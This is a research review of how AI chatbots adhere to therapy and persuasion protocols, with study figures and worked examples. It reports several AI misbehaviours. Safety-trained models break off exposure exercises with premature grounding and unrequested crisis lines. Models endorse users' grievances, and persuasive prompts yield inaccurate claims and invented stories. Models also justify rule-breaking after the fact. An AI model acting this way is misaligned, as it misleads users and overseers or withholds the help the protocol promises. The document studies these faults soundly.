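Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, studied real users who were mostly cooperative, unlike simulated students, which are built to resist. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 talked to a voice assistant at home over three days. The assistant ran on a December 2024 version of GPT-4o Realtime and delivered six kinds of session, each with its own goal, required steps and limits. Two were check-ins that only assessed mood or memory. The other four taught memory strategies, planned physical or social activities, or guided the person through memories of their past.

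The researchers defined *drift* as an assistant turn that departed from the session's goal or protocol. The main types were:

- functional drift, an action that the session doesn't allow, such as offering coping advice during a check-in
- boundary drift, a breach of the limits on the assistant's role
- process drift, such as asking several unrelated questions at once or ending too early
- content drift, material unrelated to the goal
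- misgrounded replies, which don't fit the facts of the conversation

GPT-5.4 mini labelled the turns in 449 sessions and marked 455 of 4,338 assistant turns (10.5%) as drift. The last column of the table shows how many of the required therapeutic components the assistant delivered.

| Session | Turns with drift | Sessions with any drift | Most common type | Components delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
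| Mental health check-in | 7.9% | 28 of 73 | Functional | 90% |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 11.5% | 31 of 74 | Functional | 92% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 11.4% | 36 of 76 | Functional | 80% |
| Physical wellness | 24.4% | 43 of 76 | Boundary | 54% |
| Social wellness | 5.2% | 12 of 74 | Functional | 59% |
| Exploring your past | 2.0% | 10 of 76 | No single type | 85% |

Drift was clustered, and 64% of sessions had none. If drift had occurred at random across turns, at each session type's own rate, a little under half of sessions would have had none. Once the assistant drifted, the drift lasted 2.1 turns on average, and 2.8 in physical wellness sessions.

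In the social wellness sessions, the assistant rarely did anything it shouldn't have, but it left out about four in ten of the required components, which include drawing out the person's motivation and making an action plan. Drift alone is a poor measure of adherence because each reply could suit the one before it even if the session was incomplete.

Drift was also more common later in most sessions. In the physical wellness session, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth to 38% about two thirds of the way through. This looks like the instructions losing their effect over time, but the later part of that session also involves planning changes to exercise, sleep or stress, when it may be harder to stay within the assistant's role. Moving the planning stage earlier would help separate the two explanations.

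### How much drift did the judge miss?

Viranda and colleagues checked the labels on 12 further sessions. People marked 30 turns as drift, and GPT-5.4 mini flagged 15 of them, with no false positives. Its sensitivity to drift was therefore 0.5 and its specificity was 1, so correcting for judge error doubles the observed rate. The overall drift rate would rise to 21%, and the rate for physical wellness to 49%. The assistant would then have kept to the protocol in 79% of its turns instead of nearly 90%.

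The doubled figure is uncertain. The judge's sensitivity was estimated from only 30 drifting turns, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds, which gives an overall rate between 16% and 32%. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional false alarms. Twelve sessions of average length contain about 115 assistant turns, so around 85 had no drift. If the judge wrongly flagged 3.5% of such turns, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 85. With that false-alarm rate, the corrected overall rate would be 15%.

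In a second check, however, the judge didn't undercount drift overall. Across 36 sessions that the first author had labelled, its average estimate of the drift rate was 2 percentage points higher than the human one. But it agreed poorly with the human labels about which sessions had more drift (an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). Given both checks, the true rate could be close to the observed 10.5% or about twice as high. Viranda and colleagues treat the drift results as exploratory for this reason. The judge was better at recognising missing components, so the evidence that sessions were incomplete is stronger.

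### When caution interrupts the treatment

In some treatments, the same reply can be right in one phase and wrong in the next. In prolonged exposure, the trauma therapy that Suhas BN and colleagues used in their tests, the therapist prepares the client, then has them relive the memory, and finally helps them make sense of it. Soothing or interpreting may be fine in the last phase, but while the client is reliving the memory, it can teach them that the memory is too dangerous to face.

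Suhas BN and colleagues had four models reply to 250 client turns from synthetic therapy conversations. Three model judges scored whether each reply followed the current phase of the protocol. The table leaves out the six cases of imminent risk because they are too few to support a conclusion and two of the paper's tables give conflicting scores for them.

| Protocol fidelity (0 to 1) | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) |
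|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Fidelity fell as the client's distress rose, even though the models nearly always acknowledged the distress. In one case, where a client is reliving a car accident, the reference reply just asks for a distress rating, which keeps the client in the memory. Qwen tells the client that they are safe in the room and suggests a slow breath. Gemini does much the same and also suggests contacting emergency services if the client can't keep themselves safe.

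The most common fault was this kind of premature grounding, or drawing the client's attention back to the present too soon. Judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model mentioned crisis lines or emergency services during an exercise. Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Sonnet for two. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as an event happening now.

The paper attributes these faults to safety training. The model judges' ratings support the claim that cautious, soothing replies can interrupt exposure. The evidence that safety training is the cause is much weaker, because the experiment didn't compare any model with a version that lacks safety training. Treating a memory as a live emergency could equally be a failure to understand the context. Ordinary training to be helpful might also teach a model to calm people down.

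Some results don't fit the explanation well. Sonnet wrote "you are safe" in 34% of its replies, about as often as Qwen and Gemini, yet it scored highest. GPT-OSS-20B used the phrase in only 1.6% of replies and scored lowest.

The researchers then tested the same models on 146 CBT exercises, in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. All four did well. In 29 further exercises, the researchers added signs of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to everyday problems like housework. Qwen and Gemini responded as before. Sonnet still completed 97% of the exercises, but judges flagged safety material in 31% of its results, up from 0.7%. GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate fell from 92% to 71%.

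Suhas BN and colleagues present this as the same pattern in a second therapy, but the models ranked differently. Sonnet had the best overall score in the exposure test but did worse than Qwen and Gemini here. GPT-OSS-20B's failures included empty replies and replies that stopped mid-sentence, which might be technical faults rather than avoidance.

Scoring Sonnet's check-ins as interference is also debatable. The prompt told the models to give crisis resources only if the client was in imminent danger, so giving them in any other case would break the instruction. But a client who mentions thoughts of self-harm while talking about housework has said something more urgent than the exercise, and many therapists would stop to ask about it.

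The case for caution is even stronger when no therapist is present. A clinician running an exposure session knows the client, has agreed a plan with them and can see how they are coping. A chatbot has only the text, so it can't reliably distinguish a memory from something happening now. If missing a real emergency is 100 times as bad as interrupting an exercise unnecessarily, the model should check on the client whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%. The chance may well be below 1% in a supervised session, but it could easily be higher in an unsupervised chat.

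Suhas BN and colleagues also cite evidence for caution. In one simulation, 34% of conversations between popular character chatbots and emotionally vulnerable simulated users left the user measurably worse off. A review found that only 18% of studies of client-facing systems had a procedure for detecting acute risk.

A protocol can specify when the model should be cautious, so that caution doesn't depart from the protocol. Viranda and colleagues' assistant was instructed to respond to any mention of self-harm with compassion, give the details of a crisis line and end the session. Instructions for exposure therapy could similarly state which phase the client is in, how much distress to expect, and which signs mean the model should stop the exercise and bring in a human clinician.

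## Does closer adherence make the conversation more helpful or persuasive?

Operators usually ask a model to follow a strategy as a means to some other goal. A stop-smoking service, for example, asks for reflections because it hopes they will help clients quit. Whether the model reflects, whether clients like its replies and whether they quit are separate questions. A client may enjoy a chat full of praise and tips but keep smoking, or be irritated by a session that follows motivational interviewing closely and still quit a month later.

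The same applies to persuasion. In their survey of the field, Noels and colleagues distinguish direct outcomes, such as a change of belief or behaviour, from proxies, such as how persuasive people think a message is.

### Adherence and outcome in human therapy

Among human therapists, the link between adherence and patients' outcomes is very weak on average. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 36 studies, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found average correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither differed significantly from zero, though the link with competence was stronger in studies of depression.

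Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, examined the same question in therapy for children and adolescents. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that they found a small but statistically significant effect of adherence, 0.096. It calls this figure a standardised difference in one place and a correlation in another, but either way adherence would explain less than 1% of the variation in outcomes.

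*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* followed 85 patients of 29 therapists at two clinics in Stockholm. The patients improved substantially, but neither adherence nor competence predicted who improved most. However, a sample this small would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time.

### How a weak average can hide a real effect

One reason for the weak link is that therapists in these studies often differ little from one another. In Stockholm, 76% passed the threshold for competence in CBT, and clinical trials usually train and supervise their therapists. If r is the correlation among all therapists and u is the spread of adherence in the study as a fraction of the spread among all therapists, the study will find a correlation of about

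r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With a true correlation of 0.30 and a third of the usual spread, r′ is only 0.10.

Competence may also matter more at the extremes than in the middle. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence in CBT, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst.

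Good therapists may also depart from the manual when it isn't working. If ignoring the manual and following it rigidly both lead to poor results, moderate adherence will work best, and the correlation between adherence and outcomes could be near zero even though adherence matters a lot.

Finally, therapists may stick more closely to the manual when a client is struggling. In this invented example, close adherence raises the chance of improvement by ten percentage points for every client:

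| | Close adherence | Loose adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier clients | 40 of 50 improve (80%) | 70 of 100 improve (70%) |
| Harder clients | 50 of 100 improve (50%) | 20 of 50 improve (40%) |
| All clients | 90 of 150 improve (60%) | 90 of 150 improve (60%) |

The totals show no benefit because the harder clients got most of the close adherence. Adherence can also look more useful than it is, because cooperative clients make the plan easier to follow and are more likely to improve. This second bias is probably the bigger problem for chatbots, because users who push against an instruction cause many of the lapses.

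These explanations show that adherence could matter despite the weak average, but they don't establish that it does. Researchers can test this more directly with chatbots than with therapists by randomly assigning users to models with different instructions, so that users are equally difficult in each group on average.

### What people notice in a supportive reply

Users' ratings are much easier to collect than outcomes, but users may not notice what a reply is doing. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies on nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups:

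- *soothing*, such as treating the person's feelings as understandable
- *reframing*, such as offering another way to see the situation
- *endorsing*, such as agreeing with the person about what caused the problem or who is to blame

If someone writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. She's never cared about me," a reply can soothe ("That must have hurt"), reframe ("Could she have had a lot on her mind?"), or endorse the user's view ("You're right, she's never cared"). Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing and reframing, so a soothing reply may or may not endorse the user's view.

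The table shows how each role changed the replies, in standard deviations, compared with no role.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and with the user's moral judgement 7 points more often. It usually agreed calmly, without heightening the emotion.

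Two clinically trained annotators coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults without that training rated a pool that included those 60. The experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsing. A majority of lay raters spotted 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of the instances of soothing and 67% of the instances of reframing. Lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful across roles, averaging 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no role.

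The experts also found endorsing hard to identify, with an agreement (weighted kappa) of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. But both experts had identified it in these 30 instances, so they were presumably among the clearer cases, and lay raters still missed 12 of them.

The similar ratings are weaker evidence that people don't care whether a reply takes their side. Even if endorsing the user raised a reply's rating by one point, a 13-percentage-point difference in how often replies did so would change the average rating by only 0.13. The raters were also judging replies to strangers, and people may value agreement more when the quarrel is their own. Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to users afterwards, so the study can't show whether endorsing harmed anyone.

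The results show that helpfulness ratings are a poor test of whether a model obeys an instruction such as "comfort the user but don't take sides". Ratings can even favor replies that follow a strategy less closely. For example, lay people preferred GPT-4's unguided replies, while experts in motivational interviewing (MI) rated the strategy-guided ones higher.

### Training on what users prefer

A small preference that users aren't aware of can have a large effect in training. Suppose two replies differ only in that one endorses the user's view, and users choose that one 55% of the time. With DPO, the average loss is then lowest when d, the endorsing reply's gain in log-probability over the other reply, satisfies

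βd = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

With β = 0.1, d is about 2, which multiplies the odds of endorsing by e², or about 7.4. A model that endorsed 30% of the time before training would do so 76% of the time afterwards. The example shows how a slight preference can become a strong tendency, though real training rarely reaches this ideal minimum and real replies differ in many other ways.

If users had no preference between the two replies, training on their choices would leave the rate at 30%, so it would not correct a model that already takes sides too often.

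An operator who wants to control endorsing therefore needs a separate check for it. The two model judges agreed with the average of the two experts' scores more closely (weighted kappa of 0.63 and 0.65) than the average lay rating did (0.41). Chi and colleagues suggest checking each reply for strong endorsement and adding a reframing step where appropriate. In training, an operator could combine users' preferences with a penalty for endorsing, much as Wei and colleagues penalised forbidden tactics in their courtroom experiment.

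### Eight instructions for persuading people

To measure whether people changed their minds, Hackenburg and colleagues asked UK adults to rate their support for one of 707 political positions, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 models. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation, so people who were hard to persuade should be spread about evenly across the prompts.

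The basic prompt shifted opinion by 8.34 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much better or worse the other prompts did. The last column comes from the third experiment, which tested two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Points compared with basic prompt | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
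| Mixed | Combine any of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Give many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

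The information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic one. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But in the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and was 0.9 points less persuasive, so the kind of information probably matters as well as the amount.

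The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Share of claims rated accurate, third experiment | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

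The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also made far more claims with the information prompt, so a typical conversation would have contained roughly ten inaccurate claims instead of two. An operator who chose this prompt because it is the most persuasive would also need to check the model's claims.

### Did the models follow the prompts?

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o, rather than human raters, to check whether conversations followed their assigned strategies. They gave it the text of each strategy prompt and had it score 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from 0 to 100 for how much they used each strategy. For every prompt, the assigned strategy had the highest average score. The researchers warn that using one model to grade others may be circular and advise readers not to rely heavily on the exact scores.

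The check makes it unlikely that the models ignored their prompts. But an assigned strategy can have the highest average even if many conversations barely use it. The check also doesn't show how well the models carried out each strategy.

This matters because the experiment randomly assigned instructions, not strategies. Suppose a strategy adds e points whenever a model uses it. If the model uses it in a share a₁ of conversations when told to and a₀ when given the basic prompt, the difference between the two prompts is

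(a₁ − a₀) × e

If stories add 4 points and the storytelling prompt raises their use from 10% to 60% of conversations, the prompt adds 2 points. If it raises their use only to 15%, it adds 0.2. A result near zero could therefore mean that stories don't persuade, that the models told only slightly more stories than usual, or that they told them badly.

The formula also assumes that the prompt changes nothing else, but these prompts changed several things at once. The storytelling prompt included an instruction to use facts in the stories. The deep canvassing prompt included an instruction to hold back arguments until the model understood the listener's view, although participants could leave after two turns and conversations averaged only seven.

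The storytelling prompt also called for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online. A model with no such memory would have to invent the story, which raises the same honesty problem as self-disclosure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that psychological strategies may work less well when a machine uses them, for example because people think it has less empathy. A skilled human canvasser might get very different results with the same strategies.

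The experiment is therefore good evidence about which of these prompts to give these models, which is often what an operator needs to know, but much weaker evidence that facts persuade better than stories.

### When should a counsellor depart from the plan?

Sometimes following a strategy defeats its purpose. Suppose a client who drinks a bottle of vodka a day tells a motivational interviewing chatbot, "I'm stopping completely tomorrow." The reply "You're ready for a big change" is a good reflection and contains no advice. But stopping suddenly after drinking that heavily can cause fatal seizures, so a good counsellor would urge the client to see a doctor first.

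A rule against taking sides has exceptions. Chi and colleagues point out that moral agreement can support someone who has been treated unfairly. A person whose partner hits them needs to hear that the violence is wrong, rather than be offered another way of looking at it.

The general argument against strict adherence is that a strategy is a means to an end, and whoever writes the instruction can't foresee every conversation. A counsellor who never departs from the plan will eventually harm a client by following it.

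Almost any lapse can be explained afterwards as good judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained breaking its poker rule by saying its hand had only "marginal strength", and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval explained its harmful encouragement as good for the user. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence that a departure was justified. If operators accept it, they can't tell whether the model is using judgement or just failing to follow the instruction.

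Giving models more freedom doesn't reliably help either. Hackenburg and colleagues' mixed prompt, which let the model choose any of the strategies, including information, was less persuasive than the prompt that prescribed information.

A better approach is to write the exceptions down in advance, so that someone reading only the conversation can judge whether one applied. The scale Pillai and colleagues used for psychosis already partly allows for this, because it counts an item as met if the therapist was right to leave it out.

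Suppose an exception to "no advice" applies in 20 of 1,000 replies. The model correctly identifies 95% of these exceptions but also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies as exceptions.

| | Exception applies | No exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives no advice | 1 (a missed exception) | 931 (correct) |
| Model gives advice | 19 (justified) | 49 (failures) |

An ordinary adherence score would be 93.2%, because it counts all 68 replies with advice as failures. A model that never gave advice would score 100% but miss all 20 exceptions, including the client who is about to stop drinking. If the exceptions are serious, the ordinary score ranks the worse model higher.

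The model was right about 95% of the time, but 49 of the 68 departures were still mistakes. That many mistakes may be acceptable when the exception is a medical danger and a mistake means a little unwanted advice. It would be too many if the exception were "the client might find a tip useful", since missing one of those cases does little harm.

The model could also name the exception before writing its reply. A coder could then check whether the client had described a medical danger and whether the model returned to reflecting after addressing the danger.
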